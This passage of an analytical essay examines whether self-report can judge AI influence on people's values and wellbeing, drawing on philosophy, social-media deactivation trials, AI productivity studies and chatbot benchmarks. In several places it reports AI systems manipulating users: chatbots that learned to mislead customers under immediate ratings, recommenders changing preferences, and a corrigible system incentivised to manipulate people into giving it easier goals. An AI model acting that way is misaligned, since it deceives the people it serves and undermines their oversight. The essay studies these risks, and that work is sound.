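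Another example, which the researchers adapt from Parfit, shows that an objective can leave Bob alone and still be unsafe. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would hate it. Initial reward favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, although he would score every step of his new life at −10. Natural shifts reward does too, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Real-time reward, which did badly in Bob's case, favours leaving Derek alone.

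Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable to push Derek into poetry, but this is less clear than in Bob's case. Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. A desire theorist who gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole could say that the miserable poet has the better life. The example shows more clearly that protecting someone's original wishes can require changing him, and that he may afterwards wish no one had intervened.

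Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. With a two-step horizon, the system has no incentive to expose Bob, but very short horizons favour clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon also gives the system more time to benefit from a change in the user.

ParetoUD is the most cautious objective, and it works well when a person's possible selves agree. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage Taylor towards either. For Bob, ParetoUD permits only inaction. A later version of *Constructive Alignment* says that such results show that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality".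 Inaction isn't neutral either. If an AI system were deciding whether to encourage the drinker to get treatment, ParetoUD would let his present outlook rule it out, and he would go on drinking.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Their examples are tiny, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The objectives fail even though the examples assume that the designer knows every standard a person might come to have and what would lead to it. Real developers, who know far less, therefore can't expect better information about people's preferences to remove the difficulty. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without any theory of how to weigh a friend's past and future wishes.

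### The same numbers can describe a welcome change

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same mathematics as Bob's, so any rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the two alike. If it stops the system from feeding Bob conspiracies, it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana to work out.

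A critic could reply that the numbers leave out whether the person's new outlook is true. Bob approves of the content because he believes what it told him. Carroll and colleagues themselves say that a change in beliefs should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, and that a designer could score each step by what the person would want if his beliefs were correct. On that approach, we can discount the altered Bob's approval without ranking one of his selves above the other, because he, like the bank's customer, is missing facts.

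AI can also change people's beliefs in the opposite direction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone who believed such a theory might have objected beforehand to an AI talking her out of it, but be glad afterwards that it did. Her approval alone is no better evidence than the altered Bob's, but we trust it more because we can check the claims that changed her mind.

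Checking facts doesn't help with Diana, because she isn't wrong about anything. When she has energy, she already knows that she won't want a nudge when she is tired, and no further fact will settle whether she ought to rest. In Helen's case, checking facts helps only in part. It could show whether her brother was plotting to get the house, but not how much a brother should matter to her.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people judge changes in themselves directly. While she has energy, Diana could say that she wants to become someone who exercises even when tired. This would be useful because someone may like the result of a change and still object to how it came about. But when she is tired, Diana might disagree about whether she should become that person, and the designer would again have to decide which view to follow.

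### Choosing for a self who doesn't exist yet

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to take an earlier self's objections less seriously. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach us things we could not have known beforehand and change what we care about. A woman who has never wanted children can't fully know what it would be like to love her own, and if she had one, loving it might make her glad she had it. She therefore can't choose simply by imagining both lives and picking the one she would prefer. Paul thinks she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like.

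Tomašev and colleagues infer from this that an AI system that anchored people to their current values could keep them from experiences that often change values. That is a good reason not to lock people in, but a much weaker reason for a system to push them into a new life, because on Paul's account the woman herself decides whether to find out what it is like, while nobody asked Bob whether he wanted to find out what being a conspiracy theorist was like.

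Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, takes all of a person's selves into account. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that a person whose values change should choose the option with the highest weighted total, after giving some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. We can apply this to Bob by counting only the selves he would have under each policy. If the system leaves him alone, he keeps his original outlook, and the total over three steps is +30. If it exposes him and the original Bob has weight *w*, the total is:

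*w* × (−300) + (1 − *w*) × 300 = 300 − 600*w*

With equal weights the total is zero, so the system should leave Bob alone. But exposure scores higher whenever *w* is below 0.45. If we weight the two Bobs by how long each exists, the original gets a third of the weight and the total is +100. The system then follows the same real-time policy that made him a conspiracy theorist.

Pettigrew's approach makes the disagreement clearer, but the answer depends on how much weight the person's present and future selves each get. It also matters whether she chooses those weights herself or a company chooses them for her, since the company would be making a decision about someone else's life.

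Weighing future selves can also reward manipulation. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies Pettigrew's theory to an AI system whose goals people can change. Without further safeguards, the system would have an incentive to manipulate people into giving it goals that yield higher scores. One proposed remedy is to penalise switching to such goals. A similar penalty would protect Bob, whose altered self awards 100 points at a time, but it would also penalise the clinic if treatment made the drinker easier to satisfy.

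### Does judging the process escape the problem?

We might do better to look at how the change happened than to ask either self for a verdict. Nora Ammann does this in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*. On her account, a change in someone's values is illegitimate if the person can't direct the change and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so. One of her examples is an AI assistant that guesses what its user wants to eat. The assistant could guess right more often by narrowing his tastes until he always asked for a burger and fries. He would get what he wanted every time, but would have had little control over how his tastes changed.

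Ammann's test also explains why treatment can be legitimate even though the drinker resisted it, because drink had made it hard for him to change course and the clinic made it easier. People who disagree about how much brothers matter could still agree that Helen had no real chance to test what she thought of hers if the chatbot would have supported whatever she said.

The test's implications for Bob are less clear. He can stop watching whenever he likes, but he doesn't want to. If we say that he can't really correct his course because he no longer takes criticism seriously, we need some idea of which criticisms he should take seriously. A historian who ignores people who deny the moon landings hasn't lost the ability to change her mind. The test is also too strict if it applies to every change that people don't direct. Nobody directs how grief or falling in love will change them, and young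 children don't direct their education.

In a reply to Ammann, a co-author of an earlier paper on recommender systems points out that good intentions wouldn't remove the problem. Even a wholly benevolent company would have to specify which changes are legitimate, and a system that optimised for a slightly wrong specification could learn to exploit the mistake. The co-author suggests judging an AI system's actions by the values the person would have had without it, which is the natural shifts objective in the table, but admits that this might prevent some beneficial changes. Derek's case shows that it can also allow harmful changes.

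*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which judgments an AI system should follow when people's moral judgments shift over time. It argues that the system should take account of a shift if, for instance, people have been working out what they think by making decisions, but might ignore a shift that has no legitimate cause. Applying this rule requires knowing what caused the shift, which people's answers alone won't always show. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how AI affects people's preferences over time, so that the changes are well grounded in evidence, free of manipulation and reflectively endorsed, meaning that people would approve of them after informed and unpressured thought. Reflective endorsement is a better test than whatever Helen happens to say today, but it can still give two answers. Derek could think carefully and want to be a poet, then become one, think just as carefully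 and wish he had never started.

An influence can also keep a person's values from changing when they otherwise would have. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant gradually updates its estimate of its user's values, and the user's values move towards that estimate. Friends, experience and chance also affect the user's values. If the assistant has a strong influence but learns slowly, it keeps pulling the user back towards his earlier values. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values closely, so a user can go on trusting his assistant while both fall behind a changing world. He would be unlikely to report any influence, because he would feel like the same person as before.

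The simulation can't show that this happens to real people. The researchers also stipulate a best set of values for each state of the world, so they can say that someone who is locked in is worse off, but nobody has such a standard for Helen or Derek.

Judging the process therefore mainly helps us decide how far to trust a verdict. If Helen had decided to cut her brother off after hearing his side, talking to relatives who liked him and changing her mind twice, we would have much less reason to discount her approval. She could still be worse off without him, just as someone can think long and carefully before marrying and still be unhappy.

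## Can asking better questions repair self-report?

Helen may be wrong about whether the chatbot harmed her, but she can remain the judge under better conditions. A researcher could ask her again in a year, or after a month without the chatbot. They could ask how often she sees her family instead of how satisfied she is, or first explain that the chatbot would have agreed with almost anything she said. None of these methods requires an outsider to claim to know what is good for her better than she does, so it makes sense to try them before anything more intrusive.

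### Asking later

Delay helps most when a person is missing a fact that time will supply. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. When customers rated the advice immediately, the chatbots learned to mislead them. The chatbots gave more truthful advice when the ratings came after the simulated customers had seen what they had bought, and so had more information, though no better judgment.

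Waiting doesn't help if the person never learns the relevant fact. The bank's customer will be just as content after twenty years of theft. Waiting also relies on memory. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman (2003) studied 682 patients having colonoscopies. For a random half, the doctors briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients had more discomfort in total but remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, apparently because it ended more gently. And if an influence continues while we wait, it may change the standards the person later uses to judge it.

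It is therefore better to ask at both times. Helen's rating that evening records how she felt, and her rating at Christmas may reflect some of what followed. A much lower second rating is a good reason to look more closely at the conversation.

### Asking after a break

The gamer doesn't know what his evenings would be like without the game, and he won't find out if he keeps playing. Stopping for a few weeks would give him at least some idea.

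Economists have tested this approach most thoroughly on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of the 61% who would accept less than $102, paid them to deactivate, and used the rest of that group as a control.

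Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. At the end they knew less about the news, but they scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group on an index of wellbeing that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Their answers to short text messages during the four weeks also suggested an improvement, but it was too small to rule out chance. People knew they had left Facebook, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Expectation explains less well why they were still using the app about 22% less several weeks later, when nobody was paying them to stay away.

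The break also reduced the price people put on further access to Facebook, by up to 14%. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual ways of valuing a free product may therefore overstate how much its users gain. This is plausible if people learned that they missed Facebook less than they expected, and so corrected a mistake about its value to them. But their habit may have faded instead, in which case the lower price only reflects a change in what they want. A smoker who gets through a month without cigarettes will also pay less for a packet, partly because his craving has gone, and he may not have learned anything about smoking.

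After the break, people still asked for most of the original price to stay off Facebook, even though they had felt slightly better without it. They may have cared about things that a wellbeing index doesn't measure, such as keeping up with the news. Like the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok, they may also have preferred that nobody used Facebook but not wanted to be off it while others were on it.

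In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to separate habit from self-control, using an app that tracked about 2,000 Americans' phones. They paid some participants to spend less time on social media, web browsers and YouTube. This group cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted and by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks afterward, which suggests that the use was partly habit. Other participants got a tool for limiting their own future use. They had no financial reason to set limits, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. So people wanted their future screen time to be lower than what they would choose in the moment.

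Asking people to plan ahead like this is much easier than arranging a break, and it can reveal desires they don't approve of. In the researchers' economic model, self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That estimate assumes that the plan is what the person really wants and the evening's scrolling is a lapse. This is usually reasonable, but people can make plans that are too strict and be right to break them.

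The later trials were much larger. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users before the 2020 election. Some users deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while a comparison group deactivated for only the first week. According to the abstract, the six-week group reported an emotional state 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group for Facebook and 0.041 better for Instagram. Exploratory analysis suggests that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

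These differences are tiny. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the six-week Facebook group would be doing better than a random person from the comparison group about 52 times in 100. An experiment needs around 4,400 people in each group to detect such an effect reliably, so smaller studies will often miss it. This may be why Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction when they combined ten studies of social media abstinence, with 4,674 participants in total.

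A break can therefore improve the evidence about a population without telling any one person much. A woman who feels better after six weeks off Instagram can't tell whether the break, the weather or a new job helped, unless the change is far larger than average. What people learn from a break also depends on what they do instead. Martin would learn something different from a month without Rosa if he joined the choir than if he watched television. If he ended the break after a fortnight, he might only find out how much he misses her. The trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues gave people a chatbot instead of taking one away, so they show little about what an established user would say after a long break.

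### Asking about particular facts

When a person says how satisfied she is, her answer depends on both what has happened to her and the standard she judges it by. Asking only what happened avoids some of the problems with that standard. Sen's widows might have called their health good and still been able to say how many meals they ate the day before. The man at the sales firm who now calls evenings with friends a waste of time can still say how many he had last month.

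Specific questions also help people who, like Carmita Wood, lack a concept for what happened to them. Bonnie Fisher, Francis Cullen and Michael Turner (2000) ran two surveys of American college women at the same time, each with more than 4,000 women. One asked about crimes in the style of the government's national crime survey. The other described particular acts in plain words and asked each woman whether anyone had done these to her. In the second survey, 1.7% of women reported something the researchers classed as a completed rape in the current academic year, compared with 0.16% in the first. The women in the second survey called fewer than half of these incidents rape, even though they had reported what happened.

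People can get facts wrong too. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) combined studies that compared people's estimates of their own media use with electronic records, and found a correlation of only 0.38. Martin is likely to answer "Did you see anyone yesterday?" more accurately than "How many hours a week do you talk to Rosa?"

Someone also has to choose which facts to ask about. A researcher whose questionnaire counts evenings with other people assumes these evenings are good for Martin, and he might reasonably reply that he has always preferred his own company. His answers can show that his life has changed, but he and the researcher could still disagree about whether it has got worse.

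### Asking after disclosure

If the influence was hidden, the obvious remedy is to reveal it and ask the person again. Colburn's account of covert influence suggests this test. If Priya finds out that the other couple never existed and still loves the flat, her approval counts for more than it did when she signed.

But people can keep an attitude after learning what influenced it, either because they have good grounds for it that never depended on the influence or because knowing about the influence doesn't undo its effect. Many people who learned that their autocomplete was biased shifted their opinions just as far as people who didn't know.

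In an experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975), students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers told some students that they were good at it and others that they were bad, and later admitted that they had assigned the scores at random. The students who had heard they were good still rated their own ability more highly. Because the scores were random, this difference can't have come from insight into their ability. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained how impressions can outlast the evidence for them. So telling people only that something was biased may be much less effective than also explaining what the bias does to people.

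We can't tell from one person's answer which of the two reasons applies. Asking her to justify her view may not help, because people are good at producing reasons. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and often gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down.

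Comparing groups works better. Suppose researchers fully explain the autocomplete to people who used it and show them good arguments for and against standardized testing. They show the same arguments to people who never used it. If the first group still favours testing more than the second, the explanation hasn't undone the influence. If the groups now agree, the opinions the users still hold probably don't depend on the software.

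Disclosure can also turn people against something that was good for them. Priya might be so angry with the letting agent that she stops liking a flat that suits her very well. Her new opinion of the flat would then reflect the agent's conduct more than the flat itself.

### What would a fully informed self want?

Each of these methods gives a person a bit more information or experience. Some philosophers go much further and define what is good for her by what she would want if she had all of it.

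In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie, whatever he craves. The test is what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie rather than for himself, because their needs differ. For example, Lonnie-Plus knows every language and has no use for a phrasebook, but he would want Lonnie to carry one.

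In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin counts the satisfaction of informed desires, which a person forms by appreciating what the desired things are really like. His account doesn't require advice from a second self. Helen's wish to be rid of her brother would count only if she still had it after seeing clearly what she was giving up.

David Sobel doubts that anyone could be informed enough. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argues that an adviser who compares lives must know what each is like from the inside. An Amish farmer's life, for example, feels as it does partly because he has never known any other, so someone who remembers ten years in Manhattan can't find out what it is like to be him. Even if an adviser lived each life in turn, forgot it before starting the next, and recovered all the memories at the end, Sobel sees no reason to expect that she could hold them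 all in mind and compare them fairly. He also suggests that, with so much experience, she might see the actual person's life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and prefer that person to die.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions the authority of a fully informed adviser. She argues that what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. A timid woman might have to become bold to see what is good about life on the stage, then timid again to appreciate a quiet life. If Helen's adviser is a fully informed version of her, then the more that version has to change to appreciate every possible life, the less reason Helen has to care what it wants.

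These objections seriously weaken full information as a definition of wellbeing, but a practical test can require far less information. To reconsider the quarrel, Helen needs to hear her brother's side and perhaps spend a few weeks away from the chatbot, but she doesn't need the memories of an Amish farmer. Someone still has to choose what to show her, though, and she would probably answer differently after looking through childhood photographs than after reading a list of his insults.

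### Reflection as a rule for chatbots

Anthropic uses a modest test of this kind for its chatbot, Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it herself. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources.

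Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening", which is a hypothetical version of the disclosure test. By this definition, the letting agent's invented couple counts as deception even if Priya never finds out.

Claude usually has to guess what a person would endorse, often from a single conversation. Anthropic therefore also tells it to draw on what people have learned about being good for one another, including that flattery and encouraging isolation are corrosive and that moralizing is disrespectful. This is sensible, since Claude can't have Martin spend a month away and then ask him again. But when Claude relies on this guidance, it applies a general view of what is good for people, and Martin may judge his own case differently.

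OpenAI combines respect for users' choices with some fixed rules. In the October 2025 edition of its equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), it put as many instructions as possible at a level that users can override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". But the same edition added a section on real-world ties at the root level, which users can't override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the section as discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. If Martin decided after careful thought that he wanted a chatbot to be his whole social life, he might pass a test of reflective endorsement, but he couldn't waive that rule. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, adding guidance on how its models should relate to teenagers.

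### How could anyone check?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes one way OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 points in the document, an average of fewer than three per point. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, the highest of the six models. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies, which may have raised its score, although the researchers checked their scoring guides against human judgments.

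Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the totals too seriously, because they don't reflect how important or common each situation is. They also plan to add longer conversations, which would help because dependence develops over months. But even a long scripted conversation has no real user. It can show whether a chatbot encourages a lonely man to ring his sister, but not whether he would approve of relying on the chatbot if he thought it over.

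To test whether a model can predict which users would endorse their chatbot use on reflection, researchers would have to ask users. A developer could first have its model make this prediction for a random sample of long-term users. Independent researchers could then show these people how much they had used the chatbot and for what, explain how its training had shaped its replies, pay them to stop for a month, and ask whether they endorsed their use. If 90% did, a model that always predicted endorsement would be right 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore focus on how many of the other 10% the model had identified.

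People who refused to stop for a month would be missing from the results, and they might well be the most dependent users. The first Facebook trial similarly left out the 39% of users who wanted $102 or more to deactivate.

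## Can outside evidence take the place of self-report?

A hearing test would have detected the machinist's hearing loss years before he noticed it, whatever he thought of his job. Outside evidence comes mainly from measured outcomes, randomised comparisons with people who weren't exposed, and third-party labels. These labels are judgments by an annotator, clinician or classifier that an interaction harmed someone else. All three kinds of evidence can detect things people miss about themselves, but each depends on a judgment about what is good for those people.

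| Source | What it can detect | The value judgment behind it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured outcomes, such as sleep, money, skills and social contact | Changes that a person hasn't noticed or has misremembered | More of the measured thing is better for this person | Something else may have caused the change, and researchers tend to leave out what is hard to count |
| Randomised comparison | The average effect of an influence on a group | Which outcomes matter, and whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss | The people most affected may refuse to take part, and the average may describe nobody |
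| Third-party labels | Things a chatbot did that its user didn't recognise as a problem | The labeller's idea of good advice or a good relationship | Raters disagree and lack context, and most alarms are false when harm is rare |

### Developers and the clock

People can be badly wrong even about work they do every day. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 software developers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each task.

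| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so none could observe how long a task would have taken without it. The sample of sixteen people was small, and the confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. But even a 2% increase is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made.

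The result may no longer hold. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part again, and AI seemed to cut their time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and the second experiment's lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger. So the 2025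 trial is good evidence that developers can misjudge AI's effect on their work, but it doesn't show that a developer who says today that AI saves time is wrong.

### Students and the exam

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap among about 1,000 students in Turkish high-school maths classes. Some of the students could use GPT-4 without restrictions while they practised. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took unaided.

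High school students who used generative AI in maths didn't realise that it had harmed their learning. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a significant mismatch between how much they thought they had learned and how they performed. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*. Many had copied their answers from the chatbot, but a student who has just handed in a page of correct answers has some reason to feel that she understands the topic. Other students used a version that gave them hints designed by teachers, which largely prevented the harm.

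AI sometimes helps students learn, though, and they sometimes judge its effect correctly. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, when nobody had AI. The gain faded for students who had the AI write for them but lasted for those who used it as a tutor.

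At the end, Contractor and Reyes asked the students how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. On average, the students who had been allowed to use AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while those who hadn't greatly overestimated it. This suggests that people can sometimes judge an AI tool fairly well once they have used it, though individual students may still have been wrong, since high and low guesses can cancel out in an average.

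### Why these cases are easy

If someone shows a developer the timings, he will probably accept that he was wrong, because he wanted to save time and the timings measure that. The maths students wanted to learn maths, or at least to pass the exam. In both cases, the person already accepts the standard, so the measurement corrects a factual mistake without anyone arguing about what is good for them.

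Time saved is only part of what people want from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring and asked separately about speed and value. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer without AI but isn't very important. Timing her work would show a large saving on a task she might otherwise have sensibly skipped.

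Measuring only time can also make a tool look worse than it is. In METR's second experiment, one developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If AI made his work slower but much less tiring, he might still be better off with it. The undergraduates enjoyed the session 11% more when they could use AI, and a hedonist would count that as a benefit. The 2025 trial showed that the developers were wrong about how long their tasks took, but it didn't show that AI harmed them.

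Sleep, money and social contact are harder to use as measures of harm because people disagree more about how much of them is good for someone. A sleep tracker would show that a new father sleeps two hours less than he did last year, but few fathers would conclude that the baby has harmed them. Someone who spends her savings on a trip round the world has less money, as she intended. A drop in any of these can be a reason to ask whether something has gone wrong, but it isn't enough to show that something has.

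The gamer is an even harder case. His sister could collect his bank statements, count his friends and measure his sleep, but the two of them never disagreed about those figures. He might accept every one and still say that he has lived well.

### What a randomised comparison adds

A measurement alone can't show what caused a change. If Martin sees fewer people than he did two years ago, the reason might be Rosa, his knees or the death of his wife. Random assignment deals with this for groups, because if chance decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

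The result still depends on what the comparison group does. As Contractor and Reyes point out, some studies of AI in education compare it with an active alternative, such as taking notes. If students learn less with AI than by taking notes, they may still learn more than they would by studying as usual.

Averages can also hide serious harm. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a companion chatbot raises the wellbeing of nine users in ten by half a point on a ten-point scale, and lowers the tenth user's by 4.5 points:

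average effect = 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0

A trial that reported only the average would find no effect. Researchers could get a hint of the problem by checking whether scores varied more among people with the chatbot than among people without it. But they would then have to decide whether small benefits to nine people can make up for a large harm to one, which they cannot learn from any trial.

A randomised trial also can't show who the tenth person is. Like any comparison of users with non-users, it misses harms that affect both groups, such as a general loss of trust.

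### What do clinicians agree on?

Labels from third parties look more promising for individual cases, since a clinician can read what a chatbot told a particular person. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

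Clinicians who rated the same response agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Statisticians often correct for this with a coefficient called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of responses. If each calls half the responses undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be 0.48. If each calls a fifth undesirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be 0.19.

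A high rate of agreement is most misleading when the problem is rare. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of chatbot harm. Classifications of whether a report involved harm to others matched 93.5% of the time, but the reliability coefficient was only 0.27. Two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree on nearly every report, even if they rarely pick out the same cases of harm.

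Also, the clinicians were judging replies, not what happened to the people who received them. OpenAI had written guides to a good reply. It counts someone as worryingly reliant if, for example, they seem attached to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, and it wants ChatGPT to encourage such people to connect with others. Most people would probably agree with that aim. But if two psychiatrists agree that a reply encourages human contact, that doesn't show that more human contact would be good for Martin.

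### Eight hundred ways to pass or fail

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, try to cover much more of life, including learning, money, health and friendship. They gathered ideas about good and bad chatbot behaviour from experts and existing tests, and turned them into 809 yes-or-no criteria. One language model played a user who tried to make a chatbot fail a criterion, over at most six messages, and another judged the conversation. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten chatbots tested showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for good behaviour and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for bad behaviour. Because the simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail, these figures don't estimate how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary use.

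Nineteen outside experts checked a sample of the results. The automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.667). But the experts often disagreed with one another, and the judge's agreement with a majority is less reassuring when that majority is narrow. On four criteria that several experts rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. They agreed least about whether a chatbot had properly supported someone's learning.

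Users would disagree about some of the criteria too. The benchmark counts each use of a pet name or term of endearment as a failure, and the chatbots avoided them in only 13.3% of the relevant tests. But if Rosa calls Martin "love", he may consider it one of the nicest parts of his day. In another scenario, a learner asks a chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course for her, and the chatbot passes only if it invites her to weigh them up herself. That is often good advice, but some people just want a recommendation.

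On one set of criteria, about intruding on people's planning, every chatbot failed every test of whether it avoided the harmful behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sensibly say they need to check the criteria and the judgments before blaming the chatbots. They also stress that they measure chatbot behaviour they expect to affect people, and that passing a test doesn't show that anyone became healthier or less dependent.

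The benchmark is more useful for comparing chatbots. All ten faced the same scenarios, and the share of harmful behaviour they avoided ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A developer could use such scores to notice that a new version flatters people more than the last one, even if nobody knows exactly how much harm the flattery does.

### Do raters judge harm as the affected people do?

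Little research seems to directly compare annotators' labels with the judgments of the people an AI system has affected. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *Just a strange pic*. They showed 637 annotators a selection from 1,000 AI-generated images and asked how harmful the annotators found each image and how harmful other people would find it. The annotators consistently expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves.

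If "others" means people like the rest of the annotators, the annotators must on average have overestimated how harmful other people would find the images. But some annotators had particular people in mind. One who saw an image in which every murderer was black thought that Africans might take offence. An annotator who isn't black could be right that the image is worse for black viewers than for her. So the results show that annotators' answers depend on whose harm they are asked about, but not that annotators exaggerate harm. Wang and colleagues also found that the guidelines affected which images annotators flagged, so a label can partly reflect how the guidelines were written.

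Outsiders can overestimate harm or miss it. Emergency staff greatly underestimated how many people with severe spinal injuries are glad to be alive, while an official who saw Sen's widows going about their work might have missed how ill they were. Adding more raters won't correct a mistake they all share. Ten healthy people may make the same mistake about paralysis because none of them has lived with it.

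### What can a rater know from a transcript?

A rater with a full transcript can see that a chatbot invented a fact, flattered the user or told her not to trust her family. She may not have noticed any of this, especially if she believed the invented fact.

Many studies give raters much less than this. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), annotators saw one message from a simulated user and the chatbot's reply, without knowing what vulnerability the researchers had given the user or what she was trying to do. Hiding this information keeps raters from reading danger into harmless replies, but the same reply can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. "Trust your energy and get started tonight" is decent advice for someone who keeps putting off a tax return, but it's terrible if she hasn't slept for three days because she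 is becoming manic.

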